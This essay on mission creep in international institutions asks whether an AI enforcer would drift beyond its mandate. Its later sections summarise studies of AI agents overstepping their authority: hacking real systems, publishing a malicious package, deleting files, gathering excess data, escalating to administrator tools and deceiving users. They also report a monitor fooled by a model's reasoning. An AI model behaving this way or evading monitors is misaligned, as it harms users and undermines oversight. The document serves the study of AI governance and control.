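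The larger datasets have a similar weakness, since founders who expect to do more together may write vaguer treaties. *Online appendix to “A Theory of International Organization”* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) covers 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010. Neighbouring countries with similar religions, cultures, legal traditions and political systems were far more likely to choose open-ended treaties. Both this similarity and open-ended treaties predicted later growth in scope, but in a statistical model designed for counts, only similarity still had a clear effect when both were included.

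Lenz and colleagues tried to get round this problem by looking at whether each organisation's founding members had once belonged to the same empire or federation. Such countries sign open-ended treaties more often, so they estimated growth using only the part of the treaty choice that a shared past predicts. This method works only if a shared past affects growth through the treaty alone. Former colonies of one empire often share a language and a legal system, which would help them cooperate on new subjects under any treaty. Hooghe and colleagues, who also worked on the later study, use a shared past as a measure of similarity and argue that similarity widens scope directly. The wording of the treaty probably affects growth, but by less than the gap between 3.1 and 8.1. Much of the growth also followed open decisions by governments, so it was not mission creep.

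A closed treaty seems to keep an organisation from copying institutional changes made elsewhere. As the EU gave more authority to its independent bodies, other regional organisations did the same only if they had open-ended treaties, according to *Institutional pioneers in world politics*.

A list of powers can stop keeping a mandate narrow even if nobody amends it. The World Bank's 1944 founding articles tell its officers to consider only economic factors and to stay out of members' politics, so for decades the Bank avoided subjects such as corruption. In 1990 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that it could address the quality of government where this affected economic development. By the end of that decade, fighting corruption was a major part of its work. The advice was sensible, since a bribed official can ruin a dam project. But it relied on a loose test of whether an activity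 serves the institution's purpose, which the International Court of Justice later refused to accept from the WHO.

### Staff and equipment with only one use

NATO lost its main adversary when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, attributes NATO's survival to the kinds of assets it had. Specific assets, such as a naval base, suit one purpose or place, while general assets, such as an aircraft carrier, can be used elsewhere.

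Governments cut NATO's specific assets, its plans and forces for stopping a Soviet invasion of West Germany, instead of repurposing them. By 1999 the United States had reduced its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the European members had cut more than 500,000. NATO had also reduced its short-range nuclear weapons in Europe by 80 percent.

NATO's general assets proved useful for other tasks. Officers from the member countries had planned and exercised together for forty years, and diplomats had developed routines for reaching agreement, such as letting the secretary-general circulate a proposal that took effect unless a government objected. From 1993 governments used these assets for operations over Bosnia, and later for a large peacekeeping force there. One American official told Wallander that without them NATO would be the Western European Union, a neighbouring alliance with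 a similar promise of mutual defence but few such assets. The Western European Union closed in 2011, after the EU had taken over its tasks.

Governments approved NATO's new missions, so this was not mission creep, but a standing staff that could plan almost any operation made each new mission easier to take on. The evidence comes mostly from one alliance and fifteen American officials, whom Wallander interviewed after the Bosnian operations, when it was easy to see which assets had been general. Distinguishing general from specialised assets would be more useful if founders could do it in advance, which is harder. For instance, the sensors that governments built to enforce the ban on nuclear tests look as specialised as any equipment could be, but after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, governments agreed to send the sensors' data to tsunami warning centres. The first new use of an institution's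 assets tends to be one like this, which no sensible person would oppose.

### Outside courts

An outside court, rather than the institution itself, can decide what the institution's mandate means. Judges have held institutions to their mandates when the text was fairly exact and an injured party could sue, as in the American tariff case. Where the limit was a matter of degree, as after the EU's tobacco ruling, lawmakers learned which wording would satisfy the judges.

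Courts can also exceed their own mandates, or governments may believe they have. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Heldt and colleagues describe how several American administrations accused it of "creating its own rules" and blocked the appointment of new judges. By December 2019 it had too few judges to hear a case. Southern African leaders went further in 2010 and suspended their region's tribunal after it ruled against Zimbabwe's seizure of white-owned farms. Lenz and colleagues cite a count of 28 backlashes against eleven international courts since 1990, most of them started by leaders of democracies. If principals can disable a court, it restrains them less than it restrains their agent.

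### Separate bodies to detect, decide and punish

When one body looks for violations, another judges them and a third punishes them, a body that wants to expand its mandate needs the others' cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors depend in this way on the agency's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council. The drawback of this separation is that any of the bodies can fail to act, as governments dealing with Iran have found.

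Formally separating inspection from enforcement does little to keep a mandate narrow if the same people work on both. After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN Special Commission searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes, and only the Security Council could punish Iraq for what it found. Many of the commission's inspectors were experts on loan from governments, including the United States, which was also bombing Iraq. In early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi leadership. That December the Council replaced the commission with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

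A separate judge also needs to hear both sides. The American surveillance court was independent of the NSA, but it met in secret and heard only the government's lawyers when it accepted that all phone records were "relevant". There are few cases for or against separation, and bodies that depend on others to punish usually have weak powers too, so it is hard to credit separation alone for keeping their mandates narrow.

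### Control of the budget

Heldt and Schmidtke, in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, rank institutions by how they may raise money. An agency that depends on voluntary payments from its members ranks lowest, because governments can veto even its office expenses. The highest rank goes to agencies that can also charge fees, accept private money and levy taxes.

Control of funding helped end the Federal Reserve's pandemic lending but did much less at UNESCO. The United States stopped paying its dues after UNESCO admitted Palestine, then formally left in 2019, but Palestine remained a member. Withholding money punishes the whole organisation without reversing the decision that prompted it.

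Donors had a strong hold over staffing at both the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, but Heldt and colleagues found agency slack only at the drugs office. That office was formed by a merger in 1997 and still had two governing commissions with separate budgets, which made it easy to shift blame.

UNOPS, however, was a worse example than it seemed. It charges other bodies for running their projects, and it had built up large reserves from those fees. In 2022 its head resigned after news reports that it had put about $60 million into housing and energy ventures connected to one British businessman, with very little to show for it. Donors controlled the money for each project but watched the surplus less closely. An agent that can save may be able to do much more than its annual budget suggests.

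An institution with its own income does not always grow. The European Coal and Steel Community could tax producers directly, but governments still ignored its rules and let it close.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause reverses the usual default. Without one, those who want to end a power have to win a vote, and with one, those who want to keep it do. Even so, renewal is the usual result:

- Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006. The other two, including Section 215, lapsed in 2020.
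- About half of the national emergencies declared under the American law of 1976 are still in force, thanks to yearly notices.
- In Texas, about 130 state agencies close automatically, usually after twelve years, unless the legislature votes to keep them. Roughly four reviews in five have ended with the agency continuing, and fewer than one in ten with outright abolition.

Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act is the classic example of a sunset clause failing. Parliament passed it within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, and it was due to expire after six months. Successive parliaments kept versions of it in force until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. Legislatures can also abandon sunset laws themselves. About three dozen American states copied Colorado's 1976 law on reviewing agencies, but by 1990 around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs,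 partly because the reviews took so much time.

Temporary powers lapse more often when people who can block renewal have something to gain from the lapse. The American law on independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials, expired in 1999 after their investigations had hurt both parties. In 2014 the Security Council let the UN send aid into Syria through four border crossings without the government's consent. Because the permission had an end date, Russia could force the Council to cut the crossings to two and then one, and its veto ended the arrangement in July 2023. Most members thought the aid was still needed, so an expiry clause can end useful powers as well as overgrown ones.

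The drafting matters too. When the American surveillance law lapsed in June 2026, collection went on under a certification that outlasted the law.

### Two kinds of drift

Founders have to restrain more than one party. In 1989 Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle distinguished bureaucratic drift, in which the agent moves away from what the founders agreed, from legislative drift, in which later politicians push the agent away from it. Measures against one kind of drift tend to encourage the other.

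Suppose a legislature creates an agency to inspect food factories and fears that the next majority will turn it against political opponents. It can give the director a fourteen-year term and fund the agency from inspection fees. The next majority then has little control over the agency, but neither does anyone else if the director decides that food safety includes farm wages. If the legislature instead keeps the director on one-year contracts and votes on the budget each year, the director will follow its wishes closely, even when a majority wants opponents' factories inspected first.

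The Federal Reserve is near the independent end of this range. The US Census Bureau was nearer the other end in 1942, when Congress overrode its promise of confidentiality.

Sunset clauses and budget control mainly limit bureaucratic drift, because they regularly return control of the agent to politicians. Long terms and unanimity rules for any change limit legislative drift, but in the model with three governments, unanimity also let officials stay far above the agreed scope. A closed list enforced by an outside court has the best chance of limiting both, since judges can hold the agent and later politicians to the same text until somebody openly amends it. But that depends on judges whom neither the agent nor politicians can remove, and on a list that will still make sense in thirty years.

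Open and lawful legislative drift is not mission creep, but founders may fear it just as much. A government that signs a treaty for a narrow enforcer loses the limits it agreed to whether the enforcer's staff or the other member governments widen the mandate.

### Old, narrow and left alone

Governments founded the Universal Postal Union in 1874 so that letters could cross several countries at a uniform price, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in 1875 to look after the standard metre and kilogram. Both still do recognisably the same work, and it would be encouraging if their design explained this.

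The postal union's design was not especially strict. According to the UN inspectors' reports that Heldt and colleagues used, its director-general promoted staff without oversight from governments and gave people posts they were not qualified for. Its officials evidently had agency slack, but they used it to hand out jobs rather than to take on new subjects. Governments also used the union for a political purpose unrelated to the mail when they expelled South Africa over apartheid in 1979.

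The metrology bureau's mandate grew because industry and science needed common electrical units. Governments amended the bureau's founding treaty in 1921 to cover them, and later added radiation, time and chemistry. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature instead of the metal cylinder that the bureau was founded to guard, but the bureau still has plenty of other work. The treaty worked well in 1921, since the bureau waited for governments to decide, but the amendment doesn't show resistance to pressure.

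Mostly, then, nobody wanted much more from either body. Neither has soldiers, large sums to lend or files on individuals. Their members also make the decisions themselves. Hooghe and Marks (2014) note that task-specific organisations tend to let member states decide by vote, while general-purpose ones give more authority to independent officials and courts. A postal union is a poor test of whether a narrow mandate can survive when powerful people want to use the institution for something else.

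### What the datasets miss

Even the large comparisons leave out many small or rarely recruiting institutions. Lenz and colleagues counted only organisations with at least thirty permanent staff, and Liu's job-posting data miss those that rarely recruit, such as the Benelux Union, which has 49 employees. Small organisations with limited tasks are the most likely to stay narrow, so leaving them out makes growth look more common than it is.

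The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist. Organisations with more delegated authority are less likely to die, according to research that Lenz and colleagues cite, so a list of survivors will also contain too many that gained power. The sample used by Lenz and colleagues includes two dead organisations, the Soviet bloc's trade organisation and the first East African Community, which reduces this bias a little.

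A third bias works in the opposite direction, because an institution's formal scope can stay the same while its daily work changes. Heldt and Schmidtke report that the number of tasks formally delegated to many of 72 organisations barely changed between 1975 and 2010, but staff and money changed considerably at the six organisations they themselves tracked. In Hooghe and colleagues' data, the WHO's scope barely changes for decades, while Liu finds its staff working on climate and other subjects outside the formal list. If closed treaties only push new work out of the formal record, they restrain institutions less than the comparison of 3.1 and 8.1 fields implies.

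Job postings can also suggest drift where there is none. Liu classes only about 60 percent of the IAEA's staff work as energy, and most of the rest as subjects such as health, environment and agriculture. But the agency was set up under its 1957 statute to spread the benefits of atomic energy for health and prosperity, so helping farmers breed better seeds was always within its mandate.

| Feature | Where it held | Where it failed | Strength of the evidence |
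|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of tasks | EFTA; closed regional bodies, which added 3.1 fields against 8.1 | World Bank and corruption | Moderate: large datasets, but similar members explain part of the gap |
| Single-use staff and equipment | NATO's forces against a Soviet invasion | Nuclear-test sensors and tsunami warnings | Weak: mainly one alliance, judged afterwards |
| Outside courts | US tariffs; the first EU tobacco directive | Later EU market laws; World Trade Organization appeals | Moderate: many rulings, often with limited effect |
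| Separate bodies to detect, decide and punish | Nuclear safeguards | UN Special Commission in Iraq; US surveillance court | Weak: few cases, mixed up with weak powers |
| Budget control | The Fed's pandemic lending | UNESCO; UNOPS's reserves | Weak: depends on who pays and whether the agent can save |
| Sunset clauses | Coal and steel community; independent counsels | Britain's 1974 terrorism law; 14 of 16 Patriot Act provisions | Moderate: renewal is usual, and lapses need someone willing to block it |

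## Which causes of mission creep would carry over to an AI enforcer

Founders need restraints such as sunset clauses and outside courts because institutions come under pressure to grow. If AI systems replaced an enforcer's human staff, some of that pressure might disappear. How much depends on where it comes from. In the historical record, the causes of growth sit in six places:

| Where the cause sits | Example | Would it survive without human staff? |
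|---|---|---|
| Staff | Officials who want promotion, bigger budgets or relevance | Not in the same form |
| Text | "Threat to the peace", which came to include an epidemic | Yes |
| Task | Open internal borders, which led to common asylum rules | Yes |
| Tools | Asylum seekers' fingerprints, which police may now search | Yes |
| Events | Wars, attacks and bank panics that produced emergency powers | Yes |
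| Principals | Governments that added a democratic Afghan state to a counter-terrorist mission | Yes |

The last column is a first guess, because it assumes that AI systems would bring no tendencies of their own. We can check part of that assumption, because researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents do more than anyone authorised.

### Careers and budgets

An AI system has no career, so replacing staff with one should remove the self-interest that Niskanen described. That self-interest could return through the engineers and suppliers who maintain the system, since a supplier that charges for each new function has a good reason to suggest one.

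AI systems may also overreach for other reasons. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence, drawn from the company's own Claude models. In four incidents, models doing hacking exercises broke into real organisations' systems. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

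Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. It attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The models resemble Barnett and Finnemore's conscientious officials, who go beyond their assigned areas to get an ambitious job done, more than Niskanen's careerists.

Other cases do involve concealment. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 the agent overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased logs. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting,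 and 21 came from Anthropic's published reports, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its rivals. But the catalogue does show that an AI agent can hide overreach even though it has no career to protect.

### Vague words

Vague wording in a mandate should carry over in full as a cause of mission creep, because it is as vague to a machine as to a lawyer. The closest test is of AI coding agents, which do programming chores on a user's computer. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios in which a user makes an innocent request and the agent might do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

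To isolate the effect of wording, they ran 76 scenarios twice, once with a statement in the request of what the user permitted and once without it. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which can also run other companies' models. A model called GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 0.0 percent of runs with the statement and 17.1 percent without it. For two other models, the rate was 3.9 percent with the statement and rose to 15.8 and 21.1 percent without it.

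The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points in the larger set, which also varied factors such as phrasing and clutter. It is still reasonable to conclude that AI agents respect a written limit better than one they have to infer, which supports closed lists of tasks.

A written limit that somebody can stretch is a harder problem, and Qu and colleagues' method covers only boundaries the tester can list beforehand. Anthropic's incidents, in which none of the instructions specified which systems were in scope, are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead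 much less often.

In later simulations, a model under an explicit prohibition reasoned that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry". American government lawyers reasoned similarly when they argued that every phone record was "relevant". Anthropic reports that its newer models reason this way less often, but it hasn't found out why Mythos 5 did so often.

### Jobs that don't fit the mandate

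Spillover requires only a job that an institution can't finish with the authority it has. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI models in that situation, with 30 security-testing tasks whose goal lay outside the stated scope, so an agent that respected its limits had to give up. An estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs crossed the boundary, depending on the model. Caldwell and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound, because most real tasks can be finished within the rules.

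An enforcer, though, may reach such dead ends routinely. Nuclear inspectors reach one whenever they suspect hidden material in a country that hasn't accepted the Additional Protocol. Their agency responded by asking governments for a new agreement, as founders would want an AI enforcer to do.

AI agents also exceed their authority when they don't need to. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. The four kinds of excess it records, in data, tools, task scope and duration, nearly match the four dimensions of a mandate. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already holds, but it also searches private customer files and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

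The models that finished over 90 percent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs, although 86 percent of the tasks had at least one run that succeeded without any violation. The most common excess was collecting too much data, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on 54 percent of the tasks. It expanded the task itself on only 16 percent.

Less capable models overstepped less, partly because they got less done. One model overstepped in 3 percent of runs but finished only 27 percent of the tasks. Among the models that finished most of the tasks, size made no consistent difference. In *ScopeBench*, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 stayed in scope far more often than Sonnet 4.6. More capable AI systems may therefore have more opportunities to overreach without being more inclined to take them.

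Cao and colleagues' test also exaggerates the problem, because they kept only scenarios in which trial models had taken a route that wasn't permitted at least twice in eight runs. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 percent of them.

### Tools within reach

Most historical function creep started outside the institution that held the data. Police wanted to search Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, whether or not its operators wanted to help them. If AI replaced those operators, police would still want access, and granting it would be cheaper because nobody would have to hire analysts to run the searches. Modern AI systems are also unusually general assets, in Wallander's sense, since a system that can read laboratory records for signs of a weapon can also read tax returns.

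AI agents may also choose more powerful tools than they need without being told to. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools. All six tools could do the task, but three had more power than it required. For example, to change one employee's manager in a company's records, an AI agent could file an ordinary personnel form or use an administrator's rights to overwrite the database. Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones in over 30 percent of tasks. Most models were more likely to choose tools that gave administrator rights or skipped safety checks than tools that affected more people.

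*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of several AI agents sharing one system, found that no agent exceeded its delegated task unless the actions available to it included one outside that task. Founders can therefore prevent some overreach by not building tools that allow it, much as TraceTogether's designers did by leaving out location data. But the study also found that an agent could misreport its own state while staying within scope.

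### Failures and crises

Emergencies expand an institution's powers mainly because the public and its representatives respond by granting more. Congress would probably have passed the Patriot Act just as quickly if AIs had staffed the agencies it empowered.

An AI enforcer might also react this way, on a smaller scale. In Yang and colleagues' test, the ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 started with an unnecessarily powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one after a single failure in 13 tasks and after two failures in 35.

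Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models. When nothing failed, Qwen3-30B, a small model, used a powerful tool in 6 percent of tasks. When each ordinary tool failed on its first use, the model used a powerful tool in 63 percent of tasks before trying all the ordinary ones, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked.

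Telling the model to use the least power necessary, and labelling each tool with its power, cut this early escalation to 7 percent. But the two measures mostly delayed escalation, since the model still used a powerful tool at some point in 67 percent of tasks, usually after trying each ordinary tool once.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failures, so it finished only 20 percent of the tasks under the standard instructions. An enforcer's founders would probably want it to do the same when it can't get into a laboratory. But they might regret that during a real outbreak, and the pressure to give the enforcer broader standing powers would begin then.

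A server error is a very mild crisis. Retrying always worked in these tests, but in a real emergency the ordinary means may have failed permanently.

### Asking first

The largest differences in Qu and colleagues' results came from the product around the model. They ran the same three models inside four coding products. One of them, OpenHands, stops to ask the user whether to continue, while the others are more permissive by default. The table gives the share of runs that went out of scope:

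| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, excluding runs that timed out, so asking did little harm to its performance. An enforcer could ask its principals in the same way, much as nuclear inspectors report to a board. Waiting for an answer would be harder when a dangerous shipment is leaving within the hour.

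General safety training did less to curb the use of unnecessarily powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, and this worked well. Ministral-8B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67 to 11 percent. Yet its use of unnecessarily powerful tools barely fell, from 69 to 63 percent, and in the other model it rose. Training aimed at restraint worked better, but another small model, Qwen3-8B, still chose excessively powerful tools in 27 percent of tasks.

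### Why coding tasks are weak evidence

Several of these studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which overreached in about 1 percent of runs in one test and 57 percent in another, so no single figure is a reliable estimate for an enforcer. The scenarios also last minutes, while mission creep takes years and leaves an institution with a larger scope. If an AI agent wrongly deletes a password file, the next agent doesn't gain the authority to delete passwords.

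Companies sell coding agents to finish whatever users ask for, whereas developers could train an enforcer to stop when in doubt and would presumably test it far more thoroughly. The tests of coding agents also have clear boundaries and no politics, but a powerful government could push an enforcer to read a term like "threat to international peace" broadly.

AI agents may also behave differently when nothing is at stake. Anthropic simulated the hacking exercise and counted how often each model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. Because they were in fact fake, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

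Users also report this behaviour outside laboratories. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified the failures that users reported when they delegated work to AI agents. Actions outside the intended task made up 7.5 percent, and consequential actions taken without asking 4.2 percent. Only 1.2 percent of the reports complained that the agent had asked too often.

All this evidence is enough to reject the idea that machines keep to their mandates simply because they lack ambition. But it is little help in predicting how far a carefully built enforcer would stray over thirty years, and there are serious arguments that such an enforcer might hardly stray.

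### Could copies keep a goal fixed?

Human institutions replace their staff every few decades, and each generation interprets the mandate a little differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could end this drift. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, the paper argues that people could build an institution that pursues almost any goal for millions of years, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

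Their argument starts with how little a treaty records of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the diplomats of 1945 whether an epidemic is a threat to the peace. The founders of an AI enforcer could discuss hard cases at length with an AI system and then store it. In a dispute, the institution would start a fresh copy, uninfluenced by anything since the founding, and ask for its judgment.

Copying also protects against random errors. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of misjudging a case, independently of the others, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

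Drift caused by learning is harder to prevent, because an AI system has to take in new facts to be useful, and these might shift its goals. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest often resetting systems to a tested state, and having less-exposed systems supervise those that have learned more. The institution could also give several copies different summaries of the same dispute. If the copies disagreed, it could choose an option that was not ideal but certainly not disastrous. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift this way. They claim only that this is feasible, provided people can give AI systems the intended goals in the first place, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

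Tests of current AI agents partly support them. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that every agent tested drifted from its assigned goal to some degree over long tasks. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer models running a simulated hedge fund mostly held to their goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift.

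That result favours frequent resets, but it also shows their drawback. An enforcer that starts every case afresh will treat similar cases differently, while one that reads its predecessors' files may inherit their mistakes. Human institutions have the same problem. For example, judges treated Somalia as a precedent even though the Security Council had called the case "unique".

Supervision by other AI systems can also fail. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, itself an AI system, would have caught Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Having copies of one system vote doesn't solve this either, because they share its misconceptions, and a thousand of them may all misread a word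 in the same way.

These problems may be fixable, but even a perfectly stable goal wouldn't guarantee a stable scope. Suppose founders tell an enforcer to prevent engineered plagues when only two hundred laboratories in the world could make one. Thirty years later, the equipment fits in a garage. The goal hasn't changed, but pursuing it now requires monitoring garages as well as laboratories.

*AGI and Lock-in* contains a larger example. It suggests that a dominant institution could protect itself by watching everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or settling space beyond its control. The paper presents this as a matter of survival, but a government that had agreed only to the weapons ban would see the other two as new tasks.

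Founders could store a list of permitted means along with the goal, but the list would become outdated, as any closed treaty does. The paper mentions an extreme alternative, in which the institution halts technological progress so that no unforeseen case can arise. That would keep the enforcer's instructions up to date, but it would also give the enforcer power over everyone's research.

### The people who give the instructions

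An AI enforcer could follow its instructions faithfully and still take on a larger job if somebody changed them. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution may be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. Those people would face the same temptations as the governments that turned an attack on al-Qaida into a project to build a democracy. Liu's evidence that international organisations follow their most powerful member suggests that the most powerful party's wishes would count most.

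AI could make it easier for an enforcer's principals to expand its mission. Human officials sometimes refuse, as the Census Bureau did in 1936, or leak, as Edward Snowden did. Others delay or need retraining. If an AI enforcer simply obeys, its principals could change one instruction and have every copy working on the new task the same day. Proposals for treaty-following AI, which would refuse orders that break its founding treaty, aim to restore some of that resistance.

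Founders could instead let nobody change the instructions. This would stop later governments from widening the mandate but also preserve the founders' mistakes, and Finnveden and his co-authors warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They find it plausible that a good institution would resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. Voters, or governments voting on their behalf, could still widen the mandate of an enforcer built that way.

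## Three proposed AI-era enforcers read against the record

Anyone who can change an AI enforcer's instructions or decide what they mean can change its job. Three proposals are detailed enough to show who would hold these two powers.

### The night-watchman superintelligence

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an AI that starts with narrow duties. It would stop invasions, genocides and engineered plagues, and leave single murders to national police. It would warn an aggressor first, then destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. To keep its ability to do this, it would block rival superintelligences or audit them to make sure they posed no threat.

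The post then adds three duties that have little to do with war. The AI would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early because, the post argues, today's governments can't know what they would be trading away. It would prevent "other kinds of lock-in", such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. It would also prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics". The post's example is an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal.

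All three duties rest on terms that can be stretched, and "lock-in" is the broadest. Any constitution that is hard to amend locks something in. The example given for lock-in concerns how a country governs itself. The UN Security Council reached that subject only in the 1990s, with Haiti, but the night watchman would start with it.

Several readers objected to these additions in the comments. One wrote that most negotiation tactics are "underhanded in some sense" and that no major nation would give them up. Another pointed out that war is now the last resort behind every international bargain. Once the AI removes it, governments will bargain over whatever the AI still allows, so the AI will influence the results even if its only goal is to stop invasions. This is a kind of functional spillover, and it may be why a peacekeeper would end up policing negotiations.

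The author expects hard cases and offers several ways to settle them. Founders could agree on the foreseeable ones in advance, perhaps including an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, though the author would regret that exception. A group of people, or of AIs, could rule on the rest as courts do. The AI could also simulate a named panel and adopt whatever the panel would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have".

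The judges on a simulated panel would at least not retire and be replaced by judges with other views. The bargaining rule is much worse for a narrow mandate, because the meaning of the AI's duties would change whenever the balance of power changed. Liu found international organisations informally following their strongest member, and this rule would make that practice official.

Changing the duties themselves, or retiring the AI, would take a consensus of the major powers. That protects the mandate from any one government repurposing the AI. But a ruling on an unclear case could widen the AI's job without a consensus, and undoing the ruling by amendment would require one. Officials in the three-government model used unanimity in the same way. The author also doesn't want to name the United States and China in the rules, since they may not matter in a hundred years, so somebody will have to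 decide which countries count as major powers.

The post's answer to most of this is that the AI's role is limited and temporary. The AI mainly keeps the peace until people are wiser, when they may form a world government. The post also suggests dividing the work between three systems: one to decide what to do, one to check that the action is within the AI's purview, and one to carry it out. A commenter thinks a division like this is necessary, because training an AI to be a good watchman would probably give it other values too. The division would help most if the three systems were not copies of one model.

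Another commenter suggests AI inspectors as a remedy for function creep. Human inspectors can't forget what they see in a laboratory, but an AI inspector's operators could wipe everything from its memory except its report on weapons. This would protect the laboratory's other secrets as long as the operators kept doing it. Someone replies that people would distrust the promise to wipe the memory, and that the searches would set a tempting precedent.

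Without the three extra duties, the proposed mandate would be much harder to stretch. A likely objection is that preventing war is only half the proposal's aim, and that a permanent dictatorship could be as great a loss as a catastrophe. That is a serious reason to worry about lock-in, but it doesn't make the term any easier to apply.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and several scholars have suggested modelling an AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) warns that such an agency would depend on the great powers for enforcement, as the IAEA does. He concludes that compliance will vary over time, and that an agreement should aim to give safety researchers more time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, instead of trying to delay advanced AI forever.

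But the same weakness helped keep the nuclear inspectors within their mandate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full version of MIRI's draft, borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical treaties but adds much stronger enforcement. Its main limits are numerical, based on the arithmetic operations used to train a model and on how groups of chips compare with the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip.

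| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Owning a group of AI chips | Above 16 H100s' worth, about $500,000 in 2025 | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

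Like the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in nuclear safeguards, these limits are hard to reinterpret, but they may have to be lowered. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, what takes 16 H100s today would take about 0.6 of one after three years and a fifteenth of one after five. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by the fifth year most home computers would have enough capacity, and inspectors would have reason to monitor homes.

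Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable, which is one reason they would restrict research as well. Limits on chips don't last without limits on algorithms, just as open borders didn't work without common visas. Here the drafters anticipated the spillover and wrote the research restrictions into the treaty, where governments can refuse them.

The research limits are the most flexible part of the draft. They cover work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. A division of the agreement's technical body interprets this phrase and can modify the definition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts much more than the November 2025 version, including all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November version's narrower limits still depend on how the division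 interprets "materially."

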